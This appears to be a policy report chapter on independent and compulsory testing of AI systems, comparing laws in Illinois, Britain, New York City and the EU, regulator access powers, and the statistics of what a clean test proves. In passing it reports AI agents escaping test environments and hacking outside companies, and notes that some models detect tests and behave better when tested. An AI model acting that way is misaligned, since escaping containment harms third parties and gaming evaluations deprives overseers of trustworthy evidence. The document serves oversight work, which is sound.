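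The pilot is poor evidence about whether testers are honest. The deployers volunteered, and a company that expects a bad result has no reason to join such a scheme. They also cooperated with their testers, and nobody repeated the tests to check whether a firm had been lenient with its partner. But a regulator could use the same arrangement to assess firms before licensing them, by giving two firms the same application to test without telling either about the other and comparing their reports.

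## Should independent testing be compulsory?

A law requiring independent testing of AI systems would apply to companies that stay out of voluntary schemes like Singapore's. Supporters disagree about which products it should cover, and opponents doubt it would do much good.

The broadest proposals cover every high-stakes use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by British MPs and peers, calls for a law requiring approval for AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights before anyone can provide or deploy them. Low-risk uses would face lighter rules. The committee's examples include planning social events, shopping and simple office tasks, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). Whoever grants approval would need evidence, though it might not come from an independent test. *Assuring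 growth* (2024), from the think tank Social Market Foundation, calls for a three-year roadmap to mandatory assurance standards, partly on the grounds that Britain could export testing tools.

Other proposals cover only frontier models. Future of Life Institute's *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) proposed that government or government-accredited auditors examine the most advanced general-purpose systems, with authority to prohibit a release. Center for AI Policy's *The Elite Eight* (2025) called for independent experts to evaluate every new model above a capability threshold before deployment. Illinois has enacted a weaker duty of this kind.

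Supporters of voluntary testing for frontier models include the White House, whose 2026 order on those models ruled out mandatory licensing, and Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. Someone could consistently agree with Reynolds and still want a compulsory test for a triage chatbot.

### The arguments about cost, speed and trust

Economists have a good argument that a law may be unnecessary. Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that if sellers can cheaply prove how good their products are, suspicious buyers will treat silence as bad news. Suppose ten companies sell triage chatbots. The best one publishes an independent test, and hospitals think less of the other nine. The second-best then publishes to avoid being judged alongside the rest, and so on, until every company but the worst has published.

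Voluntary testing works only if buyers know that a test is possible, can understand the results and care about them. A hospital's purchasing team might meet these conditions, but a patient who downloads a chatbot probably won't check whether it has been tested, and a job applicant has no say in which tool an employer uses to screen applications. The case for compulsory testing is therefore strongest where the people who would suffer from a bad product are not the ones who choose it.

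The usual objection is cost. A test costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, so making it compulsory favours the large one. If a thorough test costs $100,000 (the invented figure from earlier), a company that sells its chatbot to 50 hospitals can recover the money by charging each $2,000, but a start-up with one hospital customer may have to give up. Exempting small companies is reasonable for frontier models, which only rich companies can train, but a small company's chatbot can miss the same asthma attack as a large company's. For applications, it would be better to base the requirement on the risk of the use and to subsidise the first test for small developers.

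Frequent updates are a harder problem. A yearly audit may describe a version that the developer replaced ten months ago, and a full retest before every update would delay all changes, including repairs. The US Food and Drug Administration has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can get a plan of future changes approved in advance, then make those changes without a new application. Similarly, a triage chatbot could go through a full trial with patients and nurses before launch, and the tester could rerun only the written cases after each update. Rerunning them is quick, but it would miss new failures that appear only when people use the chatbot.

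The most serious objection to compulsory testing seems to be that test methods are immature. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted the uneven quality of testers' work and a shortage of skills among the market's problems. If a law requires a test that nobody can do well, testers will still issue certificates because companies will need them. The law may also keep a poor method in use long after researchers have found a better one. But few investors will pay to develop better methods if no one has to buy the tests. A legislature could at first require only a test and publication of the results, then add a pass mark once several testers can get similar answers.

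Supporters and opponents of compulsory testing both appeal to public trust. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) argues that AI won't spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments have damaged that trust. Compulsory testing would help if the tests were good, but a bad test would give an unsafe product something close to an official endorsement, and people might trust the product more as a result.

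### Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the requirement applies to companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

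The law covers "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A triage chatbot that sent 60 people with severe asthma to routine appointments over a year would not meet this definition, even if all of them died. The law would also not normally apply to a company that built such a chatbot on someone else's model.

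From 1 January 2028 each covered developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must state the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's abilities dangerous, how it would respond, and how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering. Every year the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. Companies that cross the revenue threshold later get 90 days to start.

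The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditing mostly lacks the kind of standards that accountants have had for decades, so the first few auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what the phrase means. Because the developer hires the auditor, the auditor has the usual incentive to please the client.

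The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain every deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. This is a big improvement on California's auditor registry, under which the company that paid for a report can keep it private. Rival auditors, journalists and former employees will be able to read the published copy and point out what is missing.

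Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A developer that skips the audit or fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The fine alone would not deter a large developer, though public proof that it had broken a safety law might.

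Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. Auditors verify that a developer has followed its own framework, but the law does not require anyone to test the model. If the framework promises a particular test of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, the auditor can check that the developer ran the test, recorded the result and acted on it. The developer may have complied even if the test was too easy. The law also requires a transparency report before each major release. The report must describe the extent of any involvement by outside evaluators, but a developer could apparently satisfy this requirement by reporting that there was none.

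Still, compliance audits can catch problems that a test of the model would miss. An auditor with access to records and staff might find that the developer ignored a warning in June or left an unreleased model poorly protected, neither of which a test in March could show. The audits Illinois requires are therefore useful, but someone else will have to test what the models do.

### Britain

British law gives regulators no general power to test an AI system before release or to stop its release. The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises this in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), published with its September report. The committee wants the approval scheme for high-risk systems and a single AI regulator with power to punish wrongdoing. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government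 had made no commitments when its deadline to reply passed.

Pressure had been growing since July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The minister, Narayan (2026), told another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

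Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The report identified ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and any power to halt a deployment. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation provides no guarantee when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

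On 5 December, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), Blaise Metreweli, said that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, and compared this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She wanted testing first because "Released models cannot be recalled", Constantin (2026) reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. This applies especially to open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them, and nobody can switch off every copy.

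Reynolds rejected a legal duty the next day. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and he feared they would withhold their best models if Britain passed a law. Britain would then face attacks from people using AI that its own defenders couldn't get. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. The government instead hopes to agree common rules through its 2027 G20 presidency.

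The fear of losing access is reasonable. Meta held back its AI assistant in the European Union for about nine months, until March 2025, after a dispute with data-protection regulators, and other companies have held back AI products there too. But these were mostly delays rather than permanent losses of access. Meta later refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed it. Britain is a smaller market than the EU and has less bargaining power. How a company would weigh the cost of a British test against its British sales depends largely on how long the test takes and whether the company can reuse a test it has done elsewhere.

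Reynolds's argument is much weaker for applications. A British hospital that buys a triage chatbot is subject to British law, whoever trained the underlying model. Parliament could forbid hospitals to use a chatbot that hasn't been independently tested, and an American developer would not have to hand over anything it doesn't already sell. If the software company refused the test, it would lose some sales, probably to a competitor. Byrne's reply to Reynolds, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, is more convincing for these products than for frontier models.

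### Australia and the twenty-jurisdiction survey

Australia's government considered a much wider duty than Illinois did. In September 2024, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. One would have required companies to test a system before use and monitor it afterwards. Another would have required a conformity assessment, a check that the company had followed the guardrails. The developer, a third party or a government body could have done this assessment, so it would not necessarily have been independent. In December 2025 the government's *National AI Plan* relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute instead.

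Compulsory self-assessment of this kind is common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no frontier developer of their own but matter as markets or rule-makers, counting the EU as one. Of 136 provisions in their laws, guidance, national strategies and draft bills, 90 (66%) provided for self-assessment and 30 (22%) allowed assessment by an independent third party.

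The groups of 90 and 30 provisions overlap because a rule that lets a developer either check its own system or hire an outsider counts in both. Adding the two figures would therefore count some rules twice, and some of the 30 provisions do not require an independent tester. Developers given the choice will usually do the work themselves, unless a customer or insurer asks for more.

Only 22% of the provisions in the survey were in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues also found that almost none of the evaluation bodies had power to act on their results. The survey leaves out the United States and China, so it doesn't count Illinois's law or China's filing system. It came out as a draft in August. It covers rules for general-purpose AI, so a country with strict tests for medical software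 could still look inactive.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has required independent audits of some AI applications since July 2023. Its Local Law 144 bars an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

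The main measure is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often:

**impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group**

If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the pass rates are 30% and 21%, so the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

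In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues tested whether employers were complying. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the audit and the notice. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The most obvious reading is that about 95% of employers had ignored the duty to publish an audit.

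But Wright and colleagues could not say how many employers had broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that uses a score as one consideration among several is exempt, and each employer decides whether that describes its own hiring. An outsider looking at a careers page can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law, a result Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

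The same discretion can also skew the published audits. An employer who sees a bad ratio can conclude, with a lawyer's help, that the law never applied to the tool, and then publish nothing. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers withheld bad results.

The city enforced the law weakly as well. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the Office of the New York State Comptroller, found that the responsible city agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Applicants who don't know that a tool has scored them are unlikely to complain. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right agency. The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found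 at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, so even an employer that is caught might pay less than the audit would have cost.

Even with better enforcement, New York's required audit would have been a poor test. The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job, and a tool that chose applicants at random would score close to 1. The audit also ignores age and disability. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that auditors struggled to get the data they needed and disagreed about what a legitimate auditor was. In a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen sensibly argues that whoever orders an assessment should first decide what it is for, then choose the scope, degree of independence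 and expertise to suit, because no single type of assessment can serve every goal. An impact ratio can help to expose unequal selection, but New York used it in place of a general check of hiring tools.

The New York evidence is better evidence against letting companies decide whether a duty applies to them than against compulsory testing in general, which it is sometimes used to oppose. A law on triage chatbots could fail in the same way if it covered only those that "replace" a clinician's judgement, since nearly every hospital could say that a nurse makes the final decision. A better law would cover any software that advises patients on how urgently they need care, and would require hospitals to list the products they use in a public register.

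### Platform audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission designates the services this covers, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and companies can't opt out. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations in court and lost in 2025.

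These audits assess whether the platforms meet their legal duties, many of which concern the algorithms that recommend or remove posts. The platform picks the auditor, but under the Act the auditor can't have sold the platform other services connected to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, or sell it any in the following 12. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the result isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. The platform must also publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential parts.

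The first reports came out in late 2024, most of them from large accounting firms. So the law did get audits done and published, which New York's mostly didn't. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and has its own staff to investigate platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking public data. However, it had opened that case in December 2023, nearly a year before the first audit reports, so the audits can't have prompted it. They may have helped in other cases, but the best-known penalty is stronger evidence for well-staffed regulators than for yearly audits.

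The main weakness is that the Act requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to elections or to children's wellbeing, without defining how much reduction is enough. Under the Commission's rules for the audits, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject them, but has no official number to use instead. An auditor may therefore confirm that a platform followed a careful process while its recommendations continue to harm children. Routine back-checks like Gujarat's would not solve this on their own, because a second auditor would be checking compliance with the same vague duty.

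| Law | Who decides whether it applies | Penalty for ignoring it | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In practice, the employer | Up to $500, then up to $1,500 per violation | Selection rates by race and sex |
| EU Digital Services Act | The European Commission | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Compliance with the platform's duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Fixed thresholds for computation and revenue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Compliance and internal controls |

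Illinois has avoided New York's problem of scope, because a company can't easily dispute its revenue or hide the computation used to train a very large model. But it may well repeat the EU's problem of method, since the developer writes much of the framework that the auditor will check. The legislature could reduce that risk before 2028 by requiring the auditor to say whether the developer's tests were hard enough, as well as whether it ran them.

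The evidence favours starting compulsory testing of applications with a few uses where a mistake is serious, the person affected has little choice and testers have a workable method. Triage chatbots meet all three conditions reasonably well. Doctors can agree on most clear emergencies, researchers have run trials with members of the public, and a hospital can refuse to buy a product that has no published test result. Tools that predict which employees will succeed in a job are harder to test, because the employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done. A compulsory audit of such a tool should probably begin with selection rates and the employer's evidence that the tool works, and the published report should state that nobody has tested its predictions for rejected applicants.

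## How does a regulator get access, and act on what a test finds?

A regulator learns little from a compulsory test if the company decides what the tester may see, and the test protects nobody if the regulator can't act on a bad result. Two laws address both problems. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission investigate developers of general-purpose models. In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets financial regulators obtain an expert report on a bank, insurer or other firm at the firm's expense.

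### Demanding information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documents a developer must keep and any further information it needs to judge compliance. Its request must include the purpose, a deadline and the fines for misleading answers. According to the Commission's guidance, its AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers only when these aren't enough.

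By early December 2026, the only reported uses of the powers were requests for information. The AI Office sent the first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The AI Office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, including how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

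A later round of questions concerned the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a second incident from the summer, in which Anthropic models broke into the systems of three other companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers told the Commission before the news became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. The AI Office then found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal proceedings that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing'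 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises this question about models that escape from testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The doubt probably arises because the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model that is not yet on the market. A law on AI applications could avoid the same dispute by covering any system that can affect people outside the company, whether or not it is on sale. This would include a triage chatbot on trial in one clinic, since it can already send a patient home.

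### What each level of access permits

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when documents are not enough to judge compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. How much evaluators can discover depends on what they can access.

| Access | What it adds | For the triage chatbot |
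|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account | Tests of the product as customers get it | Run asthma cases and try to talk the chatbot out of an emergency |
| A test interface with a fixed version | Thousands of repeatable runs, with settings the tester controls | Compare the chatbot before and after an update |
| Records of real use | What people actually type, and what happened next | Find patients told to wait who reached hospital that night |
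| Internal documents and staff | What the company knew and decided | See whether anyone reported the asthma failures before launch |
| Source code and model weights | Examination and modification of the model's workings | Retrain a copy to see whether a safeguard removed a behaviour or merely hid it |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. For testing an application, records of real use often help more than weights. A hospital wants to know how many patients got bad advice, which can't be learned from the weights. Queries are weak evidence that a frontier model cannot do something dangerous, because a different prompt or a little retraining might bring the ability out.

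The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to require access to a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also specify a minimum connection speed. Without one, a developer could technically comply by providing an interface too slow for more than a few hundred queries.

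The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the evaluation, as far as the test's integrity and confidentiality require. A developer that sees the test questions can prepare for them or work out which behaviour the regulator suspects. But logs can also help detect dangerous behaviour, such as a model under test attacking a real software project, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's July incident. An evaluator that has the logs switched off needs its own way to detect such an attack, and the regulation doesn't specify who should do this monitoring.

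Deep access exposes trade secrets, so the regulation requires outside experts to commit to confidentiality, and the Commission must check their information security before appointing them. If a case is heading towards a fine, the developer's named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, including other companies' secrets, but can't pass those secrets on to the developer. These lawyers and experts must report any job they take with the developer or its competitors in the three years after the investigation. A company that labels everything confidential can lose the protection if it doesn't justify each claim when asked.

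Similar rules would work for a triage chatbot, where the most sensitive material is patients' conversations rather than the code. The tester could read these conversations on the hospital's computers, with names removed, and take away only counts and short paraphrased examples.

### Appointing an expert

The Commission can find independent experts to evaluate a model through an open call, a standing list or its scientific panel of 60 experts, whose appointment it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It will need them because the AI Office has few safety staff of its own. The office employs more than 140 people but only about 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and using employee-level access at several frontier developers could occupy the whole unit.

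When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contract with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. It can still appoint an expert who has such a tie. This is sensible because the field is small, and all four organisations testing inside OpenAI in late 2026 would have ties to declare. The developer can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but the Commission decides.

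The Commission is also working on rules for the evaluators that developers hire. In July 2026, the AI Office presented specialists from 19 organisations with a system for scoring these evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Publishing the scores would partly provide the public list of approved evaluators that the code of practice needs.

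British financial regulators have much more practice at commissioning outsiders. When something at a firm worries the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), it can require a report from a "skilled person", usually a consultancy, accounting firm or law firm. In every case the FCA sets the scope and the firm pays. The FCA used this power 31 times in the year to March 2026. It appointed the skilled person itself in five cases and let the firm choose one, with the FCA's approval, in the other 26.

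That looks like the client-pays system that failed in Gujarat, except that only 11 skilled-person firms did all 31 reviews, so each is likely to want the FCA's approval again. A soft report might please one bank but lose the reviewer several later jobs. This raises the penalty, *L*, in the formula for softening a report, without random assignment. The incentive works only if the FCA can recognise a soft report, and it could also tempt reviewers to find whatever they think the FCA expects. No back-check like the one in Gujarat has measured either effect.

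The 19 reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million. Individual costs vary widely. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) puts two reviews of insurers at about £367,000 together and one of an insurance intermediary at £258,000. Even the cheapest of these would hurt a start-up selling one chatbot, so a regulator that copied the power for AI applications would need to narrow the questions for small companies or share the cost.

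The method does suit AI in one respect, because section 166 obliges a firm's suppliers, past and present, to give the skilled person reasonable help. If a bank bought its lending software, the reviewer can question the seller as well as the bank. A health regulator with the same power could order a hospital to commission a review of its triage chatbot, and the reviewer could seek evidence from the company that supplied it. Only one of the 31 reviews was mainly about technology and information management, so there is little experience of this yet.

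Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the developer to pay for the Commission's experts. This avoids disputes over fees, but it also means the Commission's budget limits how many evaluations it can order.

Skilled-person reports usually stay private, which helps persuade firms to talk openly but keeps customers from learning what the reviewer found. After the FCA declined to publish the full report on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses, a parliamentary committee published it in 2018. For AI applications, a better default would be to publish a summary of what the reviewer tested and found, leaving out security details and patients' information.

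### Fixes, withdrawals and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can instead offer commitments during talks, and the Commission can make them binding.

The EU AI Act gives the Commission more freedom than the escalating sequence of powers described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk, but lets it restrict or recall a model without one if this is "necessary and appropriate". Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also act urgently before it opens formal proceedings, keeping a model off the market while it investigates if it sees a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. *EU droht KI-Anbietern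 mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman publicly mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases.

Recalling a general-purpose model would be drastic, because every product built on it would stop working too. When Anthropic disabled two models for all customers in June 2026, anyone whose service depended on them had to find a replacement. A hospital with a chatbot built on such a model would need a backup plan, such as sending every user to the nurses' phone line. Withdrawing a single application is simpler and affects fewer people.

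Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a few million dollars in Illinois. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it normally has five years to impose the fine.

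The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules. If a fine were the only consequence, a developer that expected a disastrous evaluation might therefore prefer to refuse access and pay. The power to restrict a model prevents this, because the developer can't protect its sales by keeping the evaluator out. Any regulator of AI applications needs the power both to fine and to restrict, so that a hospital's supplier, for example, can't avoid a test by paying a fine.

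Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell have urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. This is a good reason to begin evaluations soon, even of developers nobody suspects. Nobody will know whether employee-level access works in practice until the Commission has tried to connect to a model and run its own tests.

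### Researchers nobody commissioned

Outsiders have found many failures in AI systems without being asked to test them, including those in ChatGPT Health. They have no contract to protect them, so a company can close their accounts for breaking its terms of use or threaten to sue. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), a report on a workshop with developers, academics and security specialists, records wide support for safe harbours. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, not to punish people who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

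Security researchers already have some legal protection. Since 2022, for instance, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. At the workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council argued that the law should explicitly protect other kinds of AI testing, such as tests for discrimination or harmful answers. Someone who shows that a chatbot misses asthma attacks in patients with poor English may not be covered by rules for security research, because that failure isn't a security flaw.

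A safe harbour needs limits, because a researcher who fakes a heart attack in a hospital's live chatbot could take a nurse away from a real patient. The hospital could offer a test account that never alerts staff, but the developer could then recognise the tester. A reasonable compromise is to let researchers use ordinary accounts for anything that stays inside the chatbot, and require them to arrange in advance any test that would reach a person.

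Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. In software security, they usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately, allowing time for a repair and then publishing. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that AI had no settled equivalent, and that it was unclear whom to tell when a flaw in one model affects every product built on it. The fault in the triage chatbot might lie in the hospital's settings, the software company's instructions or the developer's frontier model. A regulator could take a single report, pass it to all three organisations and set a date for publication. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened part of such a channel, with tools for complaints and whistleblowers and a reporting route for companies that build on others' models.

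Permission to test is less useful without the resources to do it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) sets out a framework that separates control over a test's design from control over the resources it needs, which are computing power, data, money and access to models. It defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and report them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies these resources. The evaluators must also be able to repeat the tests and to keep working as new models come out.

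One study applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects and to three joint exercises by the international network of public testing institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control its resources never achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. The EU's AI Office had the opposite problem and ran tests that others had designed. The sample is small, and the study relied on published documents, so it would miss any role that nobody wrote down.

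The framework makes a debatable choice in counting a charity's grant as a resource the evaluator controls. Adan and colleagues reason that no AI company can withdraw the grant, whereas they count a developer's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. Bak-Coleman, who traced testers' funding back to investors in AI, would presumably object that this is too generous to grants. A grant does protect this year's report better than credits the developer can cancel, but the evaluator is less protected when the charity decides whether to renew.

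The framework leaves legal protection for auditors to later work, and the AI Act gives uncommissioned researchers no right of access to models. A legal safe harbour and public computing grants would together give these researchers much of what they need to test applications.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester picks *n* conversations at random from those a chatbot will have, and the chatbot handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

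**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the chatbot's failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million conversations |
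|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent and come from the right population. If 2% of the chatbot's conversations are emergencies (an invented figure), a random sample of 300 would include about six. Even if the chatbot answered all six correctly, it could still miss up to 39% of emergencies, by the exact formula. A tester who cares about missed emergencies should therefore sample emergencies separately, and needs 300 of them to bound the miss rate at 1%.

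Repeating one case many times doesn't help much either. Two Claude models each recommended emergency care in all 25 runs of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' asthma case, but that result is consistent with each failing up to about 11% of the time on that case with that wording. It sets no limit on the failure rate for strokes, or even for asthma described differently.

Red-teaming is useful to a regulator because each successful attack shows a specific fault that someone can repair and test again. It doesn't measure how often the system will fail in ordinary use. Red-teamers choose whatever they think is most likely to break the system, rather than what patients would normally write, so five failures in 300 attempts doesn't mean that 1.7% of patients will get bad advice. Finding no failures doesn't set an upper limit on the rate either, because the 300 attempts are a sample of one team's ideas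 and the next team may have a better one.

Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better than in ordinary use, so even a random sample may understate the failure rate.

### Matching the response to the finding

A bare pass or fail throws away most of what a test reveals. Supervised attack tests of banks, for example, end in a plan to repair the weaknesses found. A regulator of triage chatbots could use a ladder like this:

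| Finding | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| An odd result that the company hasn't explained | Formal questions with a deadline | A complete answer |
| Too little urgency for one uncommon condition | An order to fix it by a set date | A clean result on new cases from a second tester |
| Many missed asthma attacks | A restriction, such as sending anyone with breathing trouble straight to a nurse | A fix and a trial with patients |
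| Missed emergencies of many kinds | Suspension or withdrawal | A full new assessment |
| Hidden failures or refused access | A fine, on top of any other measure | Payment, which doesn't lift the other measures |

The regulator should be able to start at any level of enforcement. It should also ask what patients will do without the chatbot. If they would turn to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has tested for triage, restricting the chatbot may protect them better than withdrawing it. If a nurse can answer the phone within minutes, withdrawing it would do patients little harm.

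The second tester's cases have to be new, because a developer told that its chatbot failed on 12 descriptions of asthma can easily make it pass those 12. The 3/*n* bound applies only to the version that produced the clean results, so after an update that could change the advice, testers need to draw a new sample as well as rerun the old cases.

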